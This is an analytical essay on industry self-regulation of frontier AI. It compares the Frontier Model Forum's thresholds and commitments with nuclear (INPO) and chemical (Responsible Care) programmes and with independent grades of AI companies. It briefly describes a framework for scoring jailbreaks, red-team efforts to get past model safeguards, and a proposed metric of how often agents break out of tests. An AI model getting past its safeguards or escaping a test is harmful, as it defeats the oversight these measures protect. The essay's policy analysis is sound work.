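| Membership conditions (2024 version) | Published safety guidelines, a review process that can delay a release, support for outside research, three years of funding | Companies that want to join |
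| Information-sharing agreement | What members may share, and what they may use it for | Members that receive information must respect the limits on its use, but nobody has to share |
| INCITS 594 (in preparation) | A formal American standard for managing frontier risks | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires it |

The biological threshold appeared in an issue brief, so a member that ignores it does not break any promise to the Forum. A brief can still matter if a company copies it into its own framework, or if a court later considers what a careful developer would have done.

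The Frontier Model Forum's annual report describes three levels of openness for biological test results: some should be public, some should go only to trusted experts, and some should stay private. Withholding some results makes sense because bioterrorists could use a detailed list of the ways a model could help them. But a company could also keep a result private because it is embarrassing, and readers outside the trusted group couldn't tell which reason applied.

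The Frontier Model Forum's newest shared method shows how its members handle revision. In *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, the Forum invites comments from anyone until 21 December 2026. It will then consult its members and include relevant comments, so outsiders can suggest changes but the members' own body decides. The Forum is also testing whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar scores, which is a good test of whether a rule is clear. Five of the six members supplied supportive statements for the announcement. Meta did not, though this doesn't necessarily mean it objected.

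The framework scores a jailbreak from zero to three on four things: how much capability an attacker gains, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains that capability gain matters most. A jailbreak that only helps flood a website with traffic may score zero on capability gain, because criminals already sell that service.

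This comparison changes as technology improves. A jailbreak that scores two in 2026 might score zero in 2028 if attackers can get the same help elsewhere by then. Such a change makes sense for engineers deciding which weakness to fix first. It would be more worrying in a rule about which models are safe to release, because the rule would become weaker every year without anybody voting to weaken it.

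A formal standard would give outsiders more influence. In *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) invited people from industry, government, universities and civil society to help write INCITS 594, a framework for managing frontier risks. Meserole supports the project. ANSI's procedures require a balance of interests and a response to objections, which makes it harder for developers to settle everything among themselves. However, formal standards usually take longer to write, and developers may still dominate because they can pay experts to attend every meeting.

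### Rules about procedures and rules about results

Rule writers must also decide whether to prescribe a procedure or a result. A restaurant inspector, for example, could require cooks to heat chicken to a certain temperature, or could test the cooked chicken for salmonella and let the cooks choose how to get rid of it.

Result rules let companies find cheap ways to reduce harm, but they only work if someone can measure the result. Procedure rules are often easier to check, but a company can follow every step and still cause harm. In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer suggested a version of the procedure rule in which each company must analyse its own risks and write a plan to control them. They meant it for cases where results are hard to measure and companies differ too much for one method to suit them all. AI safety frameworks resemble this approach.

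The International Gene Synthesis Consortium wrote its shared safety rule as a procedure. Its members make DNA to order and worry that somebody might order part of a dangerous virus. Under their Harmonized Screening Protocol, first published in 2009, they compare each ordered sequence with a database of regulated pathogens, have an expert examine suspicious matches, check who the customer is, and keep records.

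The industry nearly adopted a weaker rule. Stephen Maurer, a scholar of self-regulation, has described how two large suppliers proposed a faster automated check in 2009, while a rival group of mostly German companies wanted human experts to review suspicious orders. After critics objected to the automated version, the consortium included human review. Competition between the two groups seems to have produced a stricter rule in this case, probably because customers and the press were watching. Otherwise, suppliers might have chosen the cheaper rule.

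The protocol also has the usual weakness of a procedure rule. In 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt reported that they had obtained fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 36 of 38 suppliers, including consortium members, by disguising their orders in simple ways. A supplier could have performed the required checks and still sent a fragment. A result rule might instead require suppliers to catch, say, 95% of disguised test orders, which would give them a reason to improve their software whenever somebody invented a new disguise.

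MLCommons' AILuminate is closer to a result rule. A working group from companies, universities and other organisations chose twelve kinds of hazard, from violent crime to bad specialist advice, and wrote 24,000 prompts. They published half and kept the other half secret for official tests, so that developers can't pass by training their chatbots on the test prompts. Other AI models then judge whether the chatbot's answers are acceptable.

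Most of the grades depend on how a chatbot compares with a reference system made from small, openly available models. Suppose the reference system gives bad answers to 2% of 12,000 prompts, or 240. A chatbot earns "Good" if it gives between half and one and a half times as many (120 to 360), and "Very Good" if it gives fewer than 120. "Excellent" has a fixed limit of 0.1%, or 12 bad answers. The working group can therefore make most of the grades stricter or more lenient by choosing a different reference system.

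AILuminate's large advantage over the biological threshold is that a developer can't argue about whether 400 bad answers are "significant". But it measures only a chatbot's normal answers. A model that could explain how to make a biological weapon but normally refuses can earn a good grade, even though someone might get the explanation by jailbreaking or stealing the model. Measuring frontier risks means measuring what a model could do without its safeguards. A standard can't sensibly require every model to score low on dangerous capability, though, because the same knowledge helps people develop medicines.

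Safety frameworks therefore combine the two kinds of rule, so that crossing a capability threshold triggers required steps. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), which compares company frameworks with international risk-management standards, counts these thresholds and triggers among the concrete mechanisms the frameworks introduced.

### Three biological thresholds side by side

The Frontier Model Forum collected its members' biological thresholds in May 2025. Companies revise their frameworks, so the wording may have changed, but the comparison still shows what competitors would have to agree on to write a shared rule.

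| | Anthropic (CBRN-3) | OpenAI (High) | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | People with a basic scientific or technical background, with funding and up to a year | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Somebody with few resources |
| With what | Obtaining, making or deploying CBRN weapons | Creating known biological or chemical threats | Using dual-use scientific protocols to cause mass casualties |
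| How much help | "Significantly assist" | "Meaningful" assistance | "Significantly assist", with a "substantial increase" in ability |
| Compared with | Online resources of 2023 | Tools available in 2021 | Not specified |
| Higher threshold | Substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes | An expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat, or AI can complete the engineering work without people | None listed |

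The companies would first need a common **definition**. Suppose that researchers ask volunteers without special training to complete a harmless laboratory task that resembles part of making a weapon. With the tools of 2021, 5% succeed. With the online resources of 2023, 12% succeed, and with everything publicly available today, 26% do. With the new model, 30% succeed. (These numbers are invented.)

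If "significant" means an increase of at least 20 percentage points, the model crosses the threshold against a 2021 baseline, where it adds 25 points, but not against a 2023 baseline, where it adds 18, or today's, where it adds 4. Three careful companies using different baselines could run the same experiment, get the same results, and disagree about whether the model needs stronger safeguards.

A moving baseline also lets risk creep up. If three successive models each add 15 percentage points to the success rate, it rises from 5% to 50%, but no model crosses a 20-point threshold measured against what was available just before it. Fixing the baseline to one year avoids this, but researchers would have to decide whether early chatbots count as "online resources", and it gets harder every year to recreate what a volunteer could have found in 2021.

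The companies would also need a common **test**. The Forum suggests combining several kinds, including sets of questions, attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model, and uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who don't. It concedes that nobody knows exactly which combination is enough. A model may answer hard questions about viruses while volunteers who use it still mishandle their samples. A common test would have to specify the tasks, how hard the testers try to get the model to help, whether they switch off its safeguards first, and who does the testing. Otherwise, a company that tests its own model could avoid a bad result by making little effort to get dangerous help from it.

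A **trigger** specifies which test results require action. In the example, suppose the researchers use 2023 as the baseline and estimate an increase of 18 points, but the true figure could be from 12 to 24. A cautious rule would require action because the increase might be above 20, while a lenient one would require it only after proof that the increase is above 20. The rule must also specify when to test. If a company tests only before public release, its own employees may already have used a dangerous model for months, and thieves could have stolen it.

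Finally, the companies would have to agree on the **safeguard** required once a model crosses the threshold. The Forum's consensus doesn't require any in particular, so a company might strengthen its safeguards or just do more tests. Under the members' own frameworks, companies also assess whether a model is safe enough to release with safeguards in place. According to the Forum's comparison, OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Anthropic requires an assessment of whether they are adequate. A common rule could require particular safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers, or a result, such as a team of experts failing to get around the filters in 500 hours. Requiring a result would make it harder for a company to comply by installing a bad filter.

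Each company also wanted an exception in case its rivals were less careful. As of June 2025, Google wrote that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a similarly capable system without comparable protection. It would have to acknowledge the change publicly, confirm that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic could reconsider its safeguards in a similar situation, but it would remain more cautious than the other developer and argue for regulation.

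A common rule with real penalties would make these exceptions unnecessary among the three companies, but they would probably still want an exception for responding to a developer that never joined. The rule would have to specify who decides when that exception applies. If each company decides for itself, one careless outsider could release all three from the safeguards they agreed on.

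## How have other industries made members comply, and did harm fall?

A company that has agreed to a shared rule can still save money by ignoring it, so a self-regulatory body has to notice when members break its rules and give them a reason to stop. Two American industries tried to do this after disasters. Nuclear operators inspected one another's plants and showed the results to every operator's chief executive, while chemical companies mostly assessed themselves. The nuclear industry's body has the better reputation, but researchers have measured the effects of the chemical industry's programme much more carefully.

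### How nuclear operators police one another

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and part of its core melted. Little radiation escaped, but the accident ruined the reactor and frightened the public. A similar accident had begun at an Ohio plant eighteen months earlier, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the operators in Pennsylvania. Later that year, the nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every American company that ran a nuclear plant joined.

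Political scientist Joseph Rees described INPO's first years in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title reflects a common belief among nuclear executives that another serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry.

INPO relies mainly on inspections. Every year or two, a team of its own staff and experienced employees of other utilities spends about two weeks at each plant. They watch people run the control room and repair equipment, question them, and read the records. They compare what they see with the industry's best practice, which is often stricter than the law. Somebody who runs a control room elsewhere can recognise a shortcut that a government inspector might miss, and take good ideas home. The company has to explain how it will fix each problem, and the next team checks whether it has.

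INPO also gives each plant an overall rating but doesn't publish it, so people who live near a badly rated plant can't learn the rating from INPO. The argument for secrecy is that employees will talk more openly to inspectors if their words won't be made public. In 1992, a federal appeals court allowed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government agency that licenses reactors, to withhold INPO reports from a campaign group that had asked for them.

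INPO shows the other chief executives every plant's rating, with names, at an annual meeting. Rees's interviews suggest that executives hated to appear near the bottom.

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the operators, also considers the ratings when it sets premiums, and it requires policyholders to belong to INPO. It covers damage to their plants and the cost of replacement electricity after an accident. A somewhat higher premium probably wouldn't change a company's behavior much if its reactor earns a lot of money, but losing the insurance would. The membership requirement may therefore matter more than the discount for good ratings.

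### Peach Bottom

INPO's hardest early case was Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. According to Rees, INPO criticised the plant repeatedly in the 1980s. The company promised improvements, but little changed. On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty.

Senior people from the industry then reviewed the company's recovery plan and concluded that the trouble had started with top management rather than with the operators. Early in 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, bluntly told the company so. The company's president and chief executive both left within months, and the plant began to reopen in 1989.

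The NRC could close the plant and punish the operators, but through INPO, fellow executives could say with more authority that the company had the wrong people in charge. However, years of confidential criticism had achieved little before the government acted. By the time INPO forced the issue, the company was losing money every day on reactors it wasn't allowed to run.

INPO can also bring in the government. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) notes that INPO had twice shown its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one case. The paper borrows Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". A chief executive who ignored INPO had to consider that the NRC might intervene.

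### Did nuclear plants become safer?

The usual safety indicators improved a great deal. In the early 1980s, the average American reactor shut down automatically several times a year because something had gone wrong, but by the late 1990s it did so less than once a year. Workers received lower doses of radiation, and plants' output rose from less than 60% of their maximum in 1980 to almost 90% by 2000.

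It is hard to know how much of this was due to INPO, because there were no similar non-members to compare its members with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, point out that this problem is common in concentrated industries, where almost every company joins a programme at the same time.

Comparing the same plants before and after 1979 doesn't solve the problem, because the NRC also required better training, control rooms and emergency plans after Three Mile Island. Operators gained experience too, and some of the worst reactors closed for good, which improved the average without making any other plant safer.

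Owners also had a financial reason to improve, because they couldn't sell much electricity from a reactor that kept shutting down. Many plants later passed from regulated utilities to companies that sold power in competitive markets. The economist Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that safety didn't get worse at these plants and may have improved on some measures.

Researchers might learn more by checking whether plants improved after bad INPO ratings, but the ratings are secret. Even if they were public, an improvement might not be due to the rating, because a plant that had an unlucky year would probably do better the next year anyway.

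Finally, the indicators count small problems, not the large ones that INPO mainly exists to prevent. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a hole almost through the reactor's steel lid. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it in time. INPO probably did make American reactors safer, since decades of expert inspections are unlikely to have achieved nothing, but nobody has a good estimate of how much safer.

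### Responsible Care before outside checks

The chemical industry's trade association started Responsible Care to repair a reputation that Bhopal had badly damaged. In polls that King and Lenox cite, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Jennifer Nash compared the environmental codes of several trade associations and found that such codes appear only in industries the public sees as untrustworthy, uncontrolled or inherently dangerous.

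The association made the programme a condition of membership. Its six codes contain more than 100 management practices, on subjects from emergency planning to customer safety. The codes prescribe procedures rather than results. The pollution code, for example, calls for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but doesn't specify how much. King and Lenox observe that a company could comply by replacing a dangerous solvent or by using less paper in its offices.

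Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent in a report signed by its chief executive. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it never expelled any. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

Informal pressure might still make members comply. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran describe quarterly regional meetings where the heads of leading companies pressed others to follow the codes. Members could also teach one another cheap ways to reduce waste, and managers might come to care about safety for its own sake. But King and Lenox suspected that careless members could also use the programme as a smoke screen, by telling a court or an angry neighbour that they followed the industry's accepted practices.

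### Who joined?

A programme with weak checks may suffer from adverse selection, attracting the companies that most need its good name and least deserve it. Suppose that the name is worth $3m a year to a clean company and $8m to a dirty one, which has more to hide. Membership costs $1m. Following the rules costs the clean company another $1m, because it already does most of what they require, and the dirty company another $10m.

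If nobody checks, the dirty company can join, ignore the rules and gain $7m a year, while the clean company follows them and gains $1m. If the programme reliably expels cheats, the dirty company would have to follow the rules and would lose $3m by joining, so it stays away. Without checks, the public may eventually notice the dirty members, and the programme's name would then lose value. If the name becomes worth less than $2m to clean companies, they will leave.

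King and Lenox found the first half of this pattern in Responsible Care. Companies were more likely to be members if they polluted more than others of their size in the same line of business, or if they were in a dirtier line of business. Large companies, companies that made mainly chemicals, and companies whose names business students recognised were also more likely to be members. These companies had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation.

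King and Lenox found no rush of dirty companies into the programme by 1996, and no departure of clean ones. Perhaps the public never noticed which members were dirty. If so, membership hid them well enough to keep the programme from falling apart.

In 2003, Lenox and Nash compared four trade associations' programmes to see whether adverse selection was a general problem. Their results suggest that a believable threat of expulsion can help keep poor performers out. This fits the example above, but the four programmes were in different industries and differed in many other ways.

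### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, a US government database of the toxic chemicals that factories report releasing. They weighted the chemicals by danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated how much a typical plant of a given size and type released each year, and measured how far each plant's releases were above or below that estimate.

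Members improved more slowly than non-members, perhaps because membership made them complacent or because they differed in some way the researchers hadn't measured. In a second analysis, King and Lenox adjusted for all lasting differences between companies, in effect comparing companies before and after they joined or quit. The effect of membership was no longer statistically significant, but few companies joined or quit in those years, so this analysis could easily have missed a real effect.

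The industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the whole period, but after 1990 non-members began cutting theirs faster while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped by drawing public attention to the companies outside it. They also concede that members might have reported their emissions more honestly, or have already made the easiest improvements.

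Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to account for differences between members and non-members by looking for plants whose parent companies had joined for reasons unrelated to those plants. For example, if local politicians force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, following the pollution code will cost Dow less, so Dow is more likely to join. Its plant in Louisiana then becomes a member too, although New Jersey politicians have no power over it. If such plants become cleaner, membership is a likely cause.

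This reasoning fails if Dow's engineers learn something in New Jersey that they also use in Louisiana. But such learning would make Responsible Care look better than it was, and Gamper-Rabindran and Finger still found no reduction in pollution. In some versions of their analysis, membership increased toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee by 7% to 9%. The average plant was reducing this pollution by about 6% a year, so membership would have cancelled roughly a year of progress.

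The final estimate, from a larger sample, was worse than the earlier one, with membership raising weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution in that sample was falling by 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing about four years of progress. The size of the increase depends too much on the method for either estimate to be treated as exact. Still, these studies give no reason to think that the programme reduced its members' pollution.

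### Did members have fewer accidents?

The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a much more favorable conclusion about accidents. They counted work accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. In the raw figures, 1.59% of members' plants had such an accident in an average year, compared with 1.12% of other plants. But members owned different kinds of plants, so the researchers estimated how many accidents members would have had if they had never joined.

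To do this, the researchers used rules on hazardous air pollutants. A company that releases many of these has to install controls whether or not it joins Responsible Care, so joining costs it less. They argue that the controls, which mostly burn or absorb gases before they leave the plant, do little to prevent workplace accidents. This seems reasonable, although engineers might also repair dangerous equipment while installing the controls.

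Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that 4.31% of members' plants would have had an accident each year without the programme, and 1.32% with it, a fall of 69%. However, the result was significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard of evidence, and they found no significant effect on fatal accidents.

The estimates also contradict one another. The researchers separately estimated that, without the programme, 6.70% of members' plants would have had an accident in any given year involving leaks, fires and similar process failures, or breaches of related safety rules. But these accidents are included in the estimate for all accidents, which is only 4.31% of plants, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong by a lot.

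As a check, the researchers matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme. This gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year, less than a quarter of the main estimate. Measured against the members' actual accident rate, that would be a fall of about 30%, but matching can't adjust for differences that nobody recorded. Responsible Care may well have prevented some accidents, though probably far fewer than 69% of them.

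### What did outside certification add?

Self-assessment was a weakness, and in 2002 the association announced that independent auditors would have to certify every member. The scheme started in 2005, and members had to complete their first audits by the end of 2007. Certification lasts three years, and auditors visit both headquarters and plants.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) tested whether third-party certification reduced emissions by comparing the change in members' emissions after 2005 with the change at other plants. On average, it found no clear effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) used a similar method and found no clear effect on accidents either. Serious accidents are rare, though, so the study could have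 missed a moderate improvement.

One explanation is that the auditors checked companies' management systems rather than their emissions. In an earlier draft of the emissions study, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) explain that certification requires a company to have a system for setting environmental goals and measuring progress, but doesn't require any particular level of emissions. A company could therefore pass while polluting heavily.

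Another explanation is that auditors had less left to add, because laws covered 75% of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988. If so, certification might have achieved more in 1990.

| Study | Harm measured | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | Toxic emissions | 3,606 plants, 1987–1996 | Members improved more slowly, or no clear difference |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | Toxic pollution per employee | 2,735 plants, 1988–2001 | No reduction, and an increase in some analyses |
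| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | Serious work accidents | 2,963 plants, 1988–2001 | 69% fewer among members, with much uncertainty |
| Vidovic and colleagues | Emissions after certification | 821 plants, 1996–2010 | No clear effect |
| Li and colleagues | Accidents after certification | 1,136 plants, 1996–2010 | No clear effect |

According to the American Chemistry Council's own figures in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024), members have cut their sulphur oxide emissions by 45% since 2017, while their emissions of hazardous air pollutants have risen by 2%. The number of plants reporting those pollutants also rose, by 14%. Without figures for similar non-members, nobody can tell whether the programme contributed to either change.

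### Why might accidents fall when pollution doesn't?

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran think the difference comes from how much each improvement costs a company and how much the company gains from it. An explosion destroys equipment and brings lawsuits and higher insurance premiums. Managers can often make explosions less likely simply by focusing more on safety, and workers are eager to help because they are the ones who would get hurt. To reduce pollution, a company often has to buy new equipment or redesign its production process, and it may get nothing in return if the pollutant is legal.

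A programme with no penalties may help companies do things that are already in their interest. Chief executives who have to sign a safety report might notice that they have neglected a cheap way to prevent fires, but signing it is unlikely to make them spend $20m to reduce air pollution for people living nearby.

The accidents in the study were work accidents, so most of the victims were probably employees. Responsible Care seems to have failed on pollution, which is the better example of external harm.

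The data might also explain some of the difference. Companies estimate their own emissions, and careful members may report more of them, while an accident that kills someone or puts three people in hospital is harder to overlook. The estimated effect on accidents is also so uncertain that the two results may differ less than they appear to.

### What made the difference, and how do AI developers compare?

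A member has a financial reason to obey a rule if the penalty for breaking it, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, is more than the cost of obeying. But Lenox points out that a company can escape a voluntary body's punishment by leaving, so the most it can lose is what leaving would cost. If a rule costs $5m to follow and inspectors catch a quarter of breaches, leaving must cost more than $20m. Otherwise, even a $1bn fine won't work, because a company that gets caught will quit instead of paying.

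INPO sent expert inspectors to every plant, and a company that quit would have lost its insurance and alarmed the NRC. Responsible Care's enforcement was much weaker for its first fifteen years. It didn't require outside checks on members, and the association didn't expel those that fell behind.

King draws a similar lesson from a wider range of programmes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business. Effective programmes usually have pressure from a government or campaign groups, impartial evaluation, often by third parties, and a forum where members can negotiate new rules. But INPO and Responsible Care differed in so many ways that nobody can be sure which differences mattered most. Certification is the closest thing to an experiment because it added outside checks to a programme that hadn't required them, although the association introduced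 a new management system in the same overhaul. Emissions didn't clearly fall in response to even both changes together, so outside checks of that kind are probably not enough by themselves.

One clear advantage for frontier AI developers is that there are few of them. The Frontier Model Forum has six members, compared with several dozen nuclear utilities in 1979 and about 180 companies in the chemical association. Inspecting every member is easier in a small group, and one large member may care enough about the industry's reputation to pay more than its share. However, INPO included every company that ran an American reactor, while an AI body might include all the famous developers and still miss the one that causes a disaster.

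The utilities also had less reason to hide things from one another. King and Lenox note that government regulation limited competition between them, so a company that closed its reactor for repairs didn't have to worry much about losing customers to a rival. An AI developer that delays a model does have to worry about this, and it would be foolish to let a competitor's engineers spend two weeks reading its files. INPO's peer inspections would therefore be hard to copy, and an AI body would probably need inspectors who work for none of the developers and can't join one soon afterwards.

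Poor safety is also harder to see in AI than in either of the older industries. Everyone in the nuclear industry can count a reactor's shutdowns, and chemical companies have to report their emissions. King and Lenox say that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, and AI is currently one of them. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, complain that outsiders can learn little about how frontier developers test their models or manage risks, and that a company may use its most advanced systems internally long before anyone outside knows about them.

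A body could make performance more visible by collecting the same few numbers from every member. It might measure how many hours experts need to get past a model's safeguards, how long the developer takes to fix a reported weakness, and how often its agents break out of a test. Members might object to publishing these numbers, but INPO's experience suggests that showing them to the other chief executives would be a useful start. Sharing them wouldn't be enough to protect the public, since chemical companies' emissions were public and Responsible Care's members still didn't improve any faster than non-members.

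A company that quit the Frontier Model Forum today would lose access to shared information and attract some bad publicity, but it could still sell its models. Suppose that following a rule would delay a release at a cost of $50m, that auditors catch half of all breaches, and that the penalty is expulsion. Membership would have to be worth more than $100m for the company to gain by complying. That is hard to believe of a body whose members each contribute about $500,000 a year.

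Insurance could change this. Trout proposes that the law require catastrophe insurance. If it did, and the developers' mutual covered only members of the safety body, as the nuclear operators' mutual does, a developer that quit would have to find another insurer willing to take the risk or stop building frontier models. The nuclear operators needed the NRC and a frightening accident before they built a system like this, so AI developers may not build one without a law.

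Kierans and colleagues note that outside checks on AI often come from evaluators whom developers hire to test finished products. An evaluator that wants to be hired again may hesitate to write a damning report. Responsible Care certification also shows why it matters what auditors check, because the chemical codes, like AI safety frameworks, let each company largely set its own goals and design its own procedures. Confirming that a developer has followed its framework is useful, but an auditor should also try to jailbreak the model and steal a harmless file from the server that stores it.

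AI developers are weakest on the last condition, a regulator behind the body. The companies planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI are reportedly going ahead without government oversight, so at first there may be no regulator to step in if a member ignores it. Peach Bottom suggests this is a serious weakness. INPO could inspect and rate plants, embarrass their executives and rely on an insurer's support, but Peach Bottom still ran badly until the NRC closed it.

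Even a weak body may do some good where developers' own interests are at stake. A developer loses a great deal if somebody steals its best model, so it might welcome security advice, much as chemical companies welcomed advice on preventing fires. It loses much less if a customer uses the model to defraud strangers. An AI body that copied early Responsible Care would probably do more to prevent model theft than to protect the public from fraud.

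## Have AI companies kept the safety commitments they share?

AI companies have made joint safety promises since 2023, but no industry body has had the power to enforce them. Outsiders have tried to check whether the companies kept them, mostly by reading what they publish about themselves.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous capabilities, protect them from theft, and report what the models can and can't do. The White House didn't set up any way to monitor whether the companies kept these promises.

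Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For example, a company got the point for empowering its trust and safety team if it identified such a team and documented that the team had adequate resources or authority. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed in 76% of the 480 cases, and the whole group discussed the rest.

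The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and those that signed in September averaged 44.6%. The second group still had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better. Some signatories hardly develop models.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. They averaged 17%, and eleven scored zero. (The study also gives this average as 22.9%, but 17% fits the individual companies' scores.) They averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, and no company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

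The result for model weights is surprising, since developers have a strong selfish reason to prevent theft. But the scores measure disclosure rather than conduct. A company that guards its models well but publishes nothing about it scores zero, and it may have stayed silent to avoid helping thieves. Companies have to publicize rewards for people to claim them, so the 34% is probably closer to what companies actually did.

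The scores can also overstate how well companies kept their commitments. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting child sexual exploitation. Companies that don't make image or audio models automatically passed most of the indicators on labelling AI-generated images and sound. The study also can't show what companies would have done without the commitments. All 16 described their models' capabilities, for example, but they would have wanted to advertise those anyway.

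The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74% compared with 41% for the other ten companies. In Responsible Care, by contrast, dirtier companies were more likely to join. The gap doesn't show that the Forum improved its members, because the Forum required new members to have published safety guidelines and so selected companies that were already fairly open. Wang and colleagues also awarded one of the 30 points largely for belonging to the Forum, though this accounts for only about 3 percentage points of the gap.

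### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Others signed later. This promise is much easier to check than most of the White House commitments, because anyone can see whether a company has published a framework.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Cohere, Naver and G42 published theirs by the deadline. xAI had only a draft by then, and it took about six months to publish the final version it had promised within three. Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had also signed, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that neither had a framework sixteen months after the deadline. Bad grades seem to be the worst consequence they have faced.

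In Seoul, the companies also made a harder promise, that each would decide what level of risk was intolerable and would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. This promise is hard to check because every company sets its own level.

No one has the job of settling disputes about whether companies have kept their commitments. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* mentions several lapses in 2025, including shorter safety testing at OpenAI and a late safety report from Google DeepMind, which came weeks after the company released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. Time reported that sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them.

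### Independent grades

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, grades the leading developers twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, it collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and current harms. Seven outside experts gave the companies letter grades in the areas they knew about, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the areas. On its scale, an A is worth 4, a B 3, a C 2 and a D 1.

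| Company | White House score, end of 2024 | Index grade, winter 2025 | Index grade, summer 2026 | Safety framework in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | C+ (2.66) | Yes |
| OpenAI | 83% | C+ | C (2.28) | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | C | C (2.01) | Yes |
| Meta | 67% | D | D+ (1.32) | Yes |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | D | D- (0.88) | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | D- | D- (0.87) | No |
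| xAI | Did not sign | D | F (0.65) | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | D | F (0.47) | No |
| Mistral | Did not sign | Not graded | F (0.33) | No |

Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, reported that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had earned some of the worst grades possible in the winter. Four companies did worse in the summer and only Meta did better, but small changes in these grades mean little. OpenAI, for example, missed a C+ by 0.02. The institute had also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. xAI's grade may have fallen partly because it had stopped answering the institute's survey.

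The Index also has some of the same weaknesses as the White House study. It relies mainly on public documents and can't verify what companies claim. Two of its indicators give companies marks for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A careful company could lose marks for not doing these things.

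In the survey, companies disclosed some practices they rarely publicize. OpenAI, for example, said that outsiders finished testing a model only after the company's own staff had used it widely for some time.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. It concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a lasting replacement.

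### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic became the first company to publish a safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. It called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable. If a model became dangerous before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would have to pause.

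On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3.0, which has no such pledge. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic still makes some promises that don't depend on its competitors, such as keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. It now only recommends the more demanding safeguards for the industry as a whole, including security strong enough to stop thieves who work for a government. It didn't weaken any safeguard it already had.

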